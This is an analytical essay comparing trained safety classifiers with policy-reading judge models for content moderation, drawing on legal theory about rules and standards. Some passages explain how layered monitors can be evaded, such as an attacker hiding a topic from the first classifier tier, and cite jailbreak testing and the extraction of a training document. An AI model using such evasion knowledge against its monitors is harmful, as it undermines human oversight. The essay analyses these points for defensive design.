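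The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic describes the figure as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so false positives amount to at most one query in 2,000. That is a very good result for ordinary users. It may be less good for chemists, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The month's figures don't measure how many forbidden exchanges got through.

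The probe is also further from the written policy than the first-generation classifiers were. In their main analysis of probes, Cunningham and colleagues took the labels from another classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The constitution shaped the synthetic data, the data shaped that classifier, and the classifier's scores shaped the probe. Labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well, so the extra step did not visibly reduce attack resistance, but it could still have moved the probe's decision boundary for inputs that weren't attacks.

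None of these results is an agreement rate, which would require someone to write allowed and forbidden cases for each clause of the constitution, get the correct labels from its authorised interpreter, and report how often the classifier agreed on each clause. A classifier could stop nearly every attack and refuse almost no ordinary traffic while getting a rarely used clause wrong every time. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to this problem when they suggest, as future work, generating targeted examples to teach classifiers the intended boundary. Anthropic has continued to focus on attacks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and an automated system for finding weaknesses that it completed in October. That focus is reasonable when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, but it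 does not measure how closely the classifier matches the written policy.

### Training a general model on the text

Developers can also train a policy into a general model, which can then discuss the policy as well as apply it. An early method was context distillation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt of 14 invented conversations to make a language model behave like a polite and helpful assistant. The prompt was 4,600 words long and took up much of the 8,192 tokens that their models could process at once, so they wanted the same behaviour without it.

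Let p(y | x, P) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y to the input x when the text P is in its prompt. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the new model gives the same answer without P. Training adjusts q to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the training inputs:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y | x, P) · log [p(y | x, P) / q(y | x)], summed over all answers y.

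This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals zero only if both models give every answer the same probability. Developers calculate it one token at a time because they can't list every possible answer.

The new model gets more information from each example than a classifier gets from a label. A label of "forbidden" is the same for a flagrant case and a borderline one, whereas p also includes how likely the original model was to answer differently. Askell, Bai and colleagues found that training on p worked better than fine-tuning the model on the prompt, which suggests that learning to behave as though the text were present is different from learning to predict it.

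But q can only be as good as p. If the original model misreads a clause with the policy in its context, the new model learns the misreading. The match also holds only on inputs like those in training, a limitation that a fixed classifier shares.

The first distilled texts were example conversations and short instructions, not moderation policies. According to a review of earlier work in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), researchers moved on to detailed task instructions and step-by-step reasoning in 2022. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) achieves the same saving by training a model to compress any prompt into a few special tokens, so a new prompt needs no new training. That would remove the main inconvenience of distillation for an organisation that changes its policy often, provided that the compressed version preserves the policy's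 exceptions.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) distils the written reasoning along with the answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that reasoning models give safer answers when they have the policy, but a comprehensive policy makes the context very long. Training therefore has to teach the model to identify the relevant parts of the policy and what they require. A fixed classifier has no comparable step that anyone can read.

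The paper also gives a reason for caution about the examples. Its researchers used stronger reasoning models to teach weaker ones, and found that larger teachers gave harmful answers to the training prompts less often. So the choice of teacher affects how well the student learns the policy, even when the policy text stays the same.

### Claude's constitution and its reasons

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is much more ambitious than the one for its chemical weapons classifier. Willison (2026) puts it at more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of real traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens, so including the constitution every time would nearly triple the text to process. Operators can reduce the computation by storing the processed text and reusing it, but training the constitution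 into the weights is still attractive because it removes the need to include the text.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) weighs clear rules against judgment. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder for a manipulative user to get around, but they fail in situations their writers did not foresee. The constitution therefore reserves firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very costly, where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Chemical weapons fit these criteria well, and Anthropic guards against them with fixed classifiers. Most of what Claude does falls outside these cases, and there Anthropic generally prefers judgment.

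Anthropic tries to explain the rules it sets in Claude's constitution. One reason is that it considers Claude capable enough to use judgment once Claude understands the considerations, much as an employer trusts an experienced professional. The other is that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues believe unexplained rules generalise badly, because training on a narrow behaviour can change a model's behaviour much more widely. In their example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of that person's needs.

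If this is right, the reasons in a policy are useful even when the policy isn't in the prompt, because they influence what the model does in cases the training examples didn't cover. The argument is plausible, and Anthropic presents it as its current understanding, but the constitution includes no experiment comparing the same rules with and without their reasons.

Anthropic says in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude generates training conversations as well as data that helps the model learn and understand the constitution. A model can learn such a document almost word for word. Willison recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt, and that Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed the company had used the document in training.

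Unlike a fixed classifier, a model like this can give reasons for its decisions. When asked why it refused a request, it can point to a principle, consider an objection and sometimes change its answer. But the reason it gives may not be what produced the refusal, and a model that can recite a clause may still fail to apply it. Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution, and treats the text as the final authority on what Anthropic intended. Askell told the legal publication Lawfare that publishing the constitution helps people tell whether bad behaviour was intended or a failure of training.

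Anthropic now also uses this ability for monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude returns the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The paper's example instruction is a single sentence, so the standard Claude applies presumably comes mostly from training. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

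At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with the written policy. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. The method also weakens the argument from cost, because a short explanation no longer requires a separate large model to reread everything.

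The general model still has only the version of the constitution it was trained on, so if Anthropic amends the text, every model already in use continues with the old one. This will happen, since Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues expect important changes. Newer models have a related problem. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document and the discussion of it will spread through future training data, with no clean way to filter them out. A later model may then have learned the old version, the new version and a great deal of commentary on both. Anthropic can put an amended clause in the prompt, which it could not do with a fixed classifier, but the model then has to follow that clause over the one it learned in training.

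## The case for mixed designs

An organisation can also train some parts of a filter and keep others editable. The argument for mixing them is that most of the work doesn't need the whole policy. A classifier that uses little compute can reliably tell that a request for a pasta recipe has nothing to do with pathogens, without knowing the policy's exceptions. Three published designs divide the work differently. The first puts a trained classifier in front of a judge that reads the policy, the second replaces the policy text with a library of decided cases, and the third keeps the text but shortens the reasoning about it.

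### A classifier in front of a judge

In areas such as biology and self-harm, the small classifiers that select content for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner have high recall, so they send it almost all the relevant content along with a good deal of irrelevant content.

OpenAI described one such system in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. The first tier checks only whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model places it in a taxonomy of biological threats. The taxonomy separates help with weapons, which has hardly any legitimate use, from two kinds of dual-use material. High-risk material would give real help in modifying or spreading a pathogen, even if the purpose is a vaccine, and low-risk material is general scientific explanation. The system checks users' messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

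This is a sensible division of labour. The classifier has to recognise a topic, which is much easier to learn than where acceptable help with a virology experiment ends. OpenAI can change that limit without retraining the classifier, as long as the new limit is still within biology.

The savings can be large. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. If biology made up 2% of traffic, the classifier would send about 2.6% of all content to the judge (0.02 × 0.960 / 0.737). As with Anthropic's probe, a false alarm at this stage doesn't block anything.

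The judge cannot correct a miss by the classifier, because it never receives the violation. Let r₁ be the share of violations that the classifier passes to the judge, and r₂ the share of those that the judge blocks. The system then catches r₁ × r₂ of all violations. With r₁ = 0.95 and r₂ = 0.90, that is 85.5%. Out of 1,000 violations, 950 reach the judge and it blocks 855. The other 145 get through because the classifier missed 50 and the judge wrongly allowed 95. Better wording in the policy might help the judge catch some of the 95, but not the 50, so even a perfect judge with a perfect policy would leave the system at 95%.

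How an operator measures r₂ matters. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of violations, and the judge catches 90% of all violations when it runs alone. If the judge would also have missed everything the classifier misses, the combined system still catches 90%. If the judge would have caught all of it, the combined system catches 85%. An operator can only find out which case is closer to the truth by running the judge on a sample of the content that the classifier lets through.

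OpenAI measured the recall of ChatGPT agent's classifier (96.0%) and reasoning monitor (83.8%) on different tests, so multiplying the two figures, which gives about 80%, is not a good way to estimate what the whole system catches. The classifier was tested on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-generated labels for whether each item concerned biology. The monitor was tested on deliberately hard examples labelled by biology experts, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The classifier's figure covers biology content of every kind, most of it harmless. A blunt request for help with a pathogen is presumably easier to recognise as biology than the average item, and a carefully disguised one is harder.

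Disguised requests are the main worry. OpenAI describes its safeguards as defence in depth, in which an attacker has to get past the model's own refusals and every layer of monitoring. But an attacker who hides the topic from the first monitoring tier never faces the second, so the two tiers are not separate barriers. Checking several stages of the conversation helps, because the attacker must hide the topic each time. FAR.AI, a research organisation that spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent, found three partial vulnerabilities, none of which got past all the defences. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure.

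OpenAI has since strengthened the first tier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), several classifiers now screen conversations for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a flag from any one of them sends the content to the judge, a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Some of the classifiers use the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, although the second stage of Anthropic's cascade is a trained classifier, like its first. Two classifiers that each catch 95% of violations would together catch 99.75% if their misses were independent, but only 95% if they missed the same items. Combining different kinds of classifier makes independent misses more likely.

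For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to reduce the delay that a judge causes. The system pauses the answer on the user's screen only if the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, so most users never wait. During the pause, a separate check runs, and the system then resumes or blocks the answer. But activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune these classifiers for each new model, even if the policy stays the same.

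The trained tier also limits which amendments take effect. Suppose the health forum puts a classifier for posts about medicines in front of its judge. If the forum adds an exception for donated medicines, the judge can apply it the same day, because those posts already reach it. But if the forum bans the sale of second-hand glucose monitors, the judge may receive few of the posts the new clause covers. The forum would have to retrain the classifier or lower its threshold. Lowering the threshold far enough would send every post to the judge, at the full cost of the pure design.

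### Decided cases instead of a text

A second way to mix the designs is to train a model to describe content and base the verdict on past decisions that people can edit. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) present such a system, which they built at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company behind RedNote. No model reads the policy when the filter runs.

The system works as follows:

1. A model called NoteCap, which the researchers trained on 100,000 annotated posts, turns each new post into a structured description. It copies out six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments, summarises the main claim in 150 to 200 words, and records the topic, subtopic and type of expression.
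2. A second model converts the description into a vector z.
3. The system finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000 posts that moderators have already labelled.
4. Each of those cases counts as one vote for its own label, provided that cos(z, zᵢ) ≥ τᵢ, where zᵢ is the vector of case i and τᵢ is a threshold set for that case.
5. The label with the most votes wins, and the higher average similarity breaks a tie. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

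Each case has its own threshold because some cases are better guides than others. A post whose hostility is only implied gets a high threshold, so it is used as a guide only for very similar posts.

To amend the policy, moderators search the library by keyword and by similarity to example posts for cases that the new rule might affect, and relabel them. Neither model changes. The system is a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it uses its labelled examples every time it runs, whereas the classifiers described so far use them only in training, to set their weights. An operator can therefore see which cases in the library decided a post and correct them.

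Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts that set men and women against each other, which moderators sorted into four levels of risk. The researchers used 40,000 of the 50,000 posts for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. They then added four exemptions to the policy: emotion that isn't antagonistic, such as missing a former partner; constructive views; legal education not tied to current controversies; and factual accounts of one individual that don't generalise to a group. The exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total. The table gives averages across the four risk levels.

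| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw did best before the policy change and lost very little accuracy after it. The comparison after the change was uneven, though, because CaseLaw's library had the revised labels and the fine-tuned model had probably not been retrained on them. That model had been right about 77% of the time. If it kept applying the old policy, it would be right on about 61% of posts, plus some where its old mistake happened to match the new label, and its actual figure of about 65% is close to that. The experiment shows that relabelling cases can replace retraining. Its only evidence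 that CaseLaw would beat a classifier retrained on the same revised labels is CaseLaw's lead under the original policy.

Class-RAG, a 2024 method, also retrieves examples from an editable library, yet its performance dropped as much as the fine-tuned model's. A fine-tuned language model makes Class-RAG's final decision, and it may have kept applying the old labels it had learned. If so, an editable library is of limited use when a trained model can override it.

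The prompted model's weak result should not count for much against policy-reading judges, because Lu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a medium-sized general model with no special training in applying policies. They used much stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, to write the descriptions but not to judge posts under the policy. GPT-6.1 Sol's descriptions were less consistent than NoteCap's. Over five runs on the same posts, the set of five nearest cases changed for 11.6% of the safe posts and 7.6% of the others with GPT-6.1 Sol, and for none with NoteCap.

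The design is based on the idea that how people have applied a policy is part of its meaning. A ban on stirring up hostility between men and women leaves open how sarcastic a post about husbands may be, and moderators learn the answer largely from what their colleagues have removed and left up. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators needed the codebook for the same reason. A library of cases stores this knowledge directly. It can also include distinctions that moderators draw reliably but would struggle to put into words.

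But people still have to read the policy to label many cases. If the changed labels were spread evenly, the four exemptions affected about 8,000 posts in the library. Relabeling them at a minute each would take more than 130 hours, plus the time spent checking posts whose labels didn't change. An operator whose judge reads the policy would have added four clauses instead. The system also needs a large library, since its average F1 fell from 83.8% with 40,000 cases to 64.0% with 1,000. With the full number of cases, average F1 fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. This imbalance is a problem for exceptions, because the cases they cover are often rare.

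A wrongly labeled case in the library can also lead the filter to repeat the mistake on similar posts. Lu and colleagues add new cases from the filter's logs in batches, after moderators have checked a sample and agreed with at least 95% of the labels, so up to about one new case in twenty could be wrong.

A more basic objection is that a new kind of case has no precedent. CaseLaw partly addresses this by sending a post that resembles nothing in the library to a person. This is better than returning a score for anything, as most fixed classifiers do, but it only works if the new case looks new. The Sri Lankan trade union's appeal for donated medicines would have looked very much like ordinary requests for drugs. A library built under Meta's 2022 rules would have been full of such requests, all labelled as forbidden, and they would probably have outvoted anything else. Meta left the post up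 because of the rule's purpose. CaseLaw stores the reason for each decision so that people can check it later, but it doesn't use the reasons in the vote.

Human judges can decline to follow a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases. CaseLaw has no equivalent, because its trained models determine which differences count. If two posts get nearly the same vector, they will nearly always get the same label, whatever the moderators do to the library. An exemption for factual accounts of one person therefore works only as far as the descriptions distinguish such accounts from generalisations. The layered design has the same kind of limit. An operator can move CaseLaw's limit only by retraining NoteCap or the model that produces the vectors.

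Leaving out the judge also saves less compute than it might seem, because NoteCap has to generate a description of every post, which can be longer than many judges' reasoning.

A system can also retrieve clauses of the policy instead of past cases. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) finds the policy passages most similar to the content. One model then writes the case that the content breaks the rules, another writes the defence, and a third gives a verdict. With a policy on Wikipedia vandalism in place of the safety policy, the system classified 90% of a sample of 100 edits correctly without any training. Because the system judges content against the written policy, amending the policy takes no relabelling. But the search is another first stage that can miss something. If an exception is worded very differently from the content it covers, the search may not find it,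 and the defending model can't cite it.

### Keeping the text and compressing the reasoning

The third design keeps the whole policy in the input and saves time by shortening what the judge writes. A judge that reasons in writing produces hundreds or thousands of tokens, one at a time, before its verdict, which usually takes much longer than reading the policy. *LPG* (short for Latent Policy Guardrail) replaces nearly all of that writing with ten internal steps.

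The method starts with a judge that writes out its reasoning in a fixed order. It first identifies what the user really wants, including any harmful aim hidden in a role-play or a hypothetical question. It then picks out the relevant clauses and checks whether the content violates them. Finally, it gives a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe, policy 3". This judge is the teacher for a faster student model.

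The student skips the writing in the first two steps. Normally a language model turns its last internal vector hₜ into a word, and that word becomes the next input. The student feeds a transformed version of the vector straight back in:

eₜ₊₁ = Proj(hₜ)

where e is the next input and Proj is a learned transformation. The student does this four times for the user's intent and six times for the policy, and then writes its verdict in ordinary words.

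These vectors could easily end up with no information about the policy, so training adds two requirements. The student's internal state just before the verdict has to match the teacher's at the same point, in every layer. The model also has to be able to reconstruct short summaries from the vectors: the user's intent from the first four, and the relevant clauses with a brief reason from the other six. The first requirement matters more, since accuracy on one benchmark fell by almost 20 points when the researchers dropped it. They also varied the list of clauses between training examples so that the student could not rely on memorising rules or their positions.

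The resulting 4-billion-parameter model averages 84.5% accuracy on two benchmarks and takes 748 milliseconds per item. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model of the same size that reasons in writing, averages 71.1% and takes 8,383 milliseconds, about eleven times as long.

*LPG*'s lead in average accuracy comes mostly from one benchmark, GuardSet-X, which closely resembles its training data. *LPG* scores 96.9% there, and the next best model scores 81.7%. On a harder version of DynaBench, where each item comes with about 14 clauses on average and sometimes as many as 91, *LPG* scores 72.2% and the next best model scores 71.8%. The training data included examples from both of these sources but none from PolicyGuardBench. On that benchmark, *LPG* has an F1 of 77.9%, barely ahead of the 77.0% for DynaGuard-4B, another model that reads a supplied policy, and well behind the 87.8% for GPT-4o, a general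 model from 2024.

The evidence for the compression itself is better, because the researchers also compared versions of their own model on DynaBench. The model scored 68.1% with no internal steps, 72.2% with ten, and about 73.1% with full written reasoning. The ten steps kept roughly four-fifths of the benefit of reasoning in about a fifth of the time. This fivefold speedup is a fairer measure of the method than the elevenfold one, which partly reflects how much Qwen3-4B-Thinking writes. A judge that answers directly is still faster, at around 240 milliseconds. The compression also does not shorten the input.

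The operator gives up the written reasoning that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard provides. *LPG* still names the violated clause. If the health forum's judge returned "unsafe, policy 1" for the post about £90 pens, the forum would know that the judge had treated the post as an offer to sell. It would not know whether the judge had ruled out the exemption for pharmacies or failed to take it into account. The two cases need different fixes, since the exemption may need clearer wording in the first and the model may be at fault in the second.

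Operators have even less information about content that the judge lets through. A "safe" verdict comes with no clause, so an operator investigating a missed violation can't tell which rule the judge misread. Written reasoning is most useful for these errors because the operator has no other clue to where the judge went wrong.

OpenAI warns that written reasoning is not a reliable record, so less is lost without it. An operator can also recover some of the information by experiment. Because the policy is still an input, the forum can delete the pharmacy exemption, run the same post again and see whether the verdict changes. It could also run a slower judge that writes out its reasoning on disputed cases, although that would explain the slower judge's decision and not necessarily the original one. After training, *LPG* discards the components that help turn the vectors back into summaries.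 Keeping them for audits might be worthwhile, but training rewarded those summaries for matching the teacher's, so they could be plausible even where the student had decided on other grounds.

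## Rules, standards and translation: what legal theory says

Legislatures also have to choose how much to decide in advance and how much to leave to whoever applies the text. Legal theorists call this the choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes its content before a case arises (a speed limit of 55 miles per hour), while a standard leaves that to the person applying it (a duty to drive reasonably). In the health forum's policy, clause 1, which bans offers to sell prescription medicines, is close to a rule. Clause 4, which depends on whether a reader could buy the medicine through the post, is closer to a standard.

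### What it costs to decide in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two forms. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out answers for situations that may never arise. A standard costs less to write but more to use, because people who want to comply have to guess what a court would decide, and the court then has to work out the answer for each case. The choice therefore depends mainly on how often the law will apply. If thousands of firms dispose of the same chemical in the same way, one careful study costs less than thousands of separate inquiries. If a situation is likely to come up only once, it makes sense to work out the answer when it does.

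Most of Kaplow's argument carries over to classifiers. Labelling and training are costs of creation, and the compute for each decision is a cost of application. Platforms judge so many items that the argument seems to favour a classifier, at least until the policy changes and the platform has to pay for training again.

But Kaplow's argument depends on how often each particular kind of case comes up, and total traffic is a poor guide to that. A health forum might receive thousands of plain adverts for every appeal for donated insulin. Deciding in advance how to treat the adverts is clearly worth the effort, but it may take less work to wait until an appeal arrives and think about it then. The argument therefore supports a mixed design better than it supports a classifier for everything.

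Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its complexity. A rule can be very detailed and a standard can be simple, although rules have a reputation for being crude. A classifier with billions of parameters can draw a more complicated boundary than any legislature could write. If it treats unusual cases crudely, the likely cause is that its training labels lack information, not that the answers were settled early.

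The other advantage of rules is that people can look them up before they act, but nobody can look up a classifier's boundary. A forum member can read the policy, which helps only as far as the filter matches it. The forum puts in the effort of creating a rule and can then decide cases with little effort, but its members face at least as much uncertainty as they would under a standard. For some filters the operator may want this uncertainty, since a readable boundary would help people get past a chemical weapons filter, for example.

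### Plain cases and the purpose of a rule

The best-known example in this literature is a ban on vehicles in a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, pointed out that the ban plainly covers a car, but that it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

Hart developed the idea in his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, calling this feature of language "open texture". Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, someone has to weigh the child's enjoyment against the quiet of the park for the first time. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, but they would then be deciding cases before they knew what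 was at stake in them.

This is what happens when an organisation trains a fixed classifier. The function f(x) has a value for every post, including posts that nobody involved in the training imagined. A careful operator might try to preserve something like Hart's penumbra by sending posts with middling scores to human moderators.

That precaution works only if difficult cases get middling scores, and a famous objection to Hart suggests that many won't. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how the legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked about a group of patriots who wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, so it falls within the word's core meaning, but it is far from obvious that the ban should apply. Fuller concluded that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

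A member of the health forum might write, "Scammers are sending this round: 'Selling 28 amoxicillin capsules, unopened, £15, message me.' Please don't reply." The post quotes a typical advert, and a classifier trained on plain adverts might give it 0.97. The forum would block a useful warning, and no moderator would review it because the score was so high. A judge that reads the policy could make the same mistake, but its input would at least include clause 2, which allows health education.

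Schauer had defended rules in an earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), while accepting that they often give the wrong result. Every rule depends on a generalisation. A restaurant that bans dogs to protect its customers from annoyance will turn away some quiet dogs and admit some annoying people, so the rule covers both too much and too little for its purpose. Schauer argues that following it anyway lets people predict what will happen and gives the person at the door less power. If that person could ignore the rule whenever it conflicted with its purpose, the restaurant would in effect have no rule about dogs, only an instruction to prevent annoyance.

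With a trained filter, this kind of mismatch can occur in two places. The policy may fit its purpose badly, as Meta's ban on asking for drugs did during the shortage in Sri Lanka, and the classifier may fit the policy badly. Schauer's defence works reasonably well for the first mismatch, because anyone who read Meta's rules could have predicted that an appeal for medicines was at risk. It doesn't work for the second, because people who rely on the text can't predict when the classifier will depart from it. They get the bad result without the predictability, and the only remaining benefit is that the same post gets the same score each time.

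Schauer's argument also gives operators a reason to be careful about policy-reading judges. A judge that has the policy's reasons in its prompt has more scope to depart from the wording. This would have helped the Sri Lankan trade union, but it could also help a seller who invents a sympathetic story. Anthropic gives Claude some firm rules partly because it worries about manipulation, a concern close to Schauer's. Operators can tell a judge how to interpret the text, much as courts follow interpretive rules, and researchers have begun to test whether this makes AI judges more consistent.

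### When the program departs from the published text

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller told the story of a king who fails to make law in eight ways. Two of these failures are especially relevant to filters: keeping the rules secret, and publishing rules that his officials then ignore. In either case, people who try to obey the law have nothing reliable to follow.

In the Sri Lankan case, the Oversight Board complained about secrecy. A classifier raises the second problem. If it enforces a different boundary from the published policy's, it fails Fuller's test, even if some of its results are better. The classifier's rate of agreement with the policy's authorised interpreter is one measure of how serious this failure is.

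Drawing on government benefits, Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that programmers who translate policy into code regularly change it, usually without meaning to. In the United States, an agency that makes a general rule often has to publish a proposal and invite comments, and a person who faces an individual decision is entitled to notice and a hearing. A programmer's mistake affects as many people as a new rule would, but it goes through neither procedure.

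Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state used to decide who could get food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She counted more than 900 incorrect rules in the notes that accompanied software updates between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women, contrary to federal law. The system also denied food stamps to people with past drug problems, in violation of state law, and gave them to some students who didn't qualify.

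Citron estimates that the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in this period, which fits a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month. The state auditor found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases. But an error in a file did not necessarily lead to a wrong refusal, and some errors may have had causes other than badly translated rules.

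The mistakes were expensive. In April 2007, an appeals board decided that Colorado owed the federal government about $10.9 million for wrongly issued food stamps. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that the state repaid $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps, which may be the same claim at a later stage. Colorado still uses the system. According to Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), the state has paid the consulting firm Deloitte between $30 million and $50 million a year since 2018, under a contract that covers maintenance and updates.

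Human review did not prevent the errors. Caseworkers checked and finalised the system's decisions, but people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect it is malfunctioning. When staff knew a rule was wrong, they sometimes had to enter fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Newspapers reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the programmers did not fix it until March 2007.

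The first half of Citron's argument applies to trained filters with little change. Someone decides which examples to generate, how annotators should fill gaps in the policy, and where to set the threshold. Each decision can change what the filter forbids without anyone editing the policy. This can happen without bad intentions, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes and inattention.

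The second half, about missing procedures, applies less well to a private company, which usually has no duty to consult the public about its rules. The company still has reason to worry, because its engineers may build a different boundary from the one its policy team approved.

A classifier is in one respect harder to correct than Colorado's system, whose wrong rules were in decision tables. Once someone noticed that the system was applying an income limit to cancer patients, a programmer could find the line responsible, change it and record the change. Citron could count the mistakes because those records existed. A classifier that had learned the same mistake would have no such line. Staff could discover the mistake only by testing cases, and to correct it they would have to change the training data and check that the new classifier had learned the correct rule.

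Benefits agencies may be moving in this direction too. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues quote a state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that is true, there may be no table that anyone can check for errors.

Citron proposed several remedies. One was to have independent policy experts write test cases with the correct outcomes, and to run them before a system's launch, during its introduction and after every policy change. This works for classifiers as well as ordinary code, because testers need only the outputs. Another was an audit trail recording which rules the system applied at each step. A fixed classifier can log its score and version number but has no rules to record, whereas a judge that reads the policy can at least cite a clause.

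She also argued that agencies should not automate standards, because software determines the outcome for a given set of facts in advance. This was sensible in 2008, when programmers had to write out every condition by hand. It is less convincing as a general rule now that a model can take the standard itself as an input and apply it to a post its developers never considered, although only testing can show whether the model applies it correctly.

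### Text that people can argue with

In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt is more concerned with what happens to disagreement when law is written as computer code. Written law can usually be read in more than one way, so a person it affects can argue for a different reading. A court then has to choose between the readings and give reasons. Code doesn't leave room for this, because the programmer has to choose one interpretation before the program can run. Writing the program therefore combines making, interpreting and applying the law, which constitutions normally keep separate.

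Hildebrandt limits this argument to code and treats machine learning separately, so it does not automatically cover classifiers. Some of it still applies, because people also finish interpreting a classifier's policy before the case arises. Hildebrandt points out that nobody can train a model on future data. Developers therefore have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones, which is least likely to be true when circumstances change suddenly.

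She also argues that when an organisation builds a system from labelled legal texts, much of the power to interpret them passes to the people who choose which features to label. The labellers may then disrupt that scheme through their own misunderstandings. In content moderation, the equivalent groups are the people who write the codebook for edge cases and the annotators who use it. With synthetic training data, a language model does some of this interpreting.

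Other parts of the contrast fit classifiers badly. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* similarly argues that code is meant to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language. A programmer has to define "licensed pharmacy" exactly, but annotators can apply the term without an exact definition. A classifier can learn to use a vague category roughly as they do, with intermediate scores for doubtful cases.

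So a trained filter can preserve a policy's vagueness but remove the opportunity to argue about it. Suppose the member who posted about £90 semaglutide pens says that the pharmacist works for a licensed pharmacy, and that clause 3 therefore applies. This is a reasonable point, whether or not it should succeed. A policy-reading judge could consider it if someone added the information to the input. The forum could also decide that the member was right and reword clause 3. But the classifier may contain nothing corresponding to clause 3 that the member could argue about.

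But giving a model the text is not enough to meet Hildebrandt's concern. Hildebrandt's *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law* describes ambiguity as a useful feature of law because it lets courts adapt the law to new circumstances. This depends on an independent court that hears both sides. A judge model that reads the policy and blocks a post in half a second has interpreted the text without hearing either side. The member can challenge that interpretation only if the forum provides an appeal.

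### From standards to individual commands

Other legal scholars have been much more optimistic about machines. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, working paper 2015; published in the *Indiana Law Journal*, 2017) predicted a new form of law that would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a general goal, and machines would turn it into a specific command for each situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. A car's dashboard might show a speed limit calculated for that driver, on that road, in that weather. They expected this to provide the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

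A fixed classifier is similar in that it turns the organisation's general policy into a specific answer for each post. But the driver sees the speed limit before choosing how fast to drive, whereas the forum member learns the verdict after writing the post. The forum could show members a score as they type, which would help honest members but would also let sellers reword an advert until it passed.

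The prediction also assumes lawmakers can state their goal precisely. A machine programmed only to minimise road accidents would set the speed limit at zero, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept for faster travel. A platform would find it equally hard to say how many health posts it would wrongly block to prevent one illegal sale.

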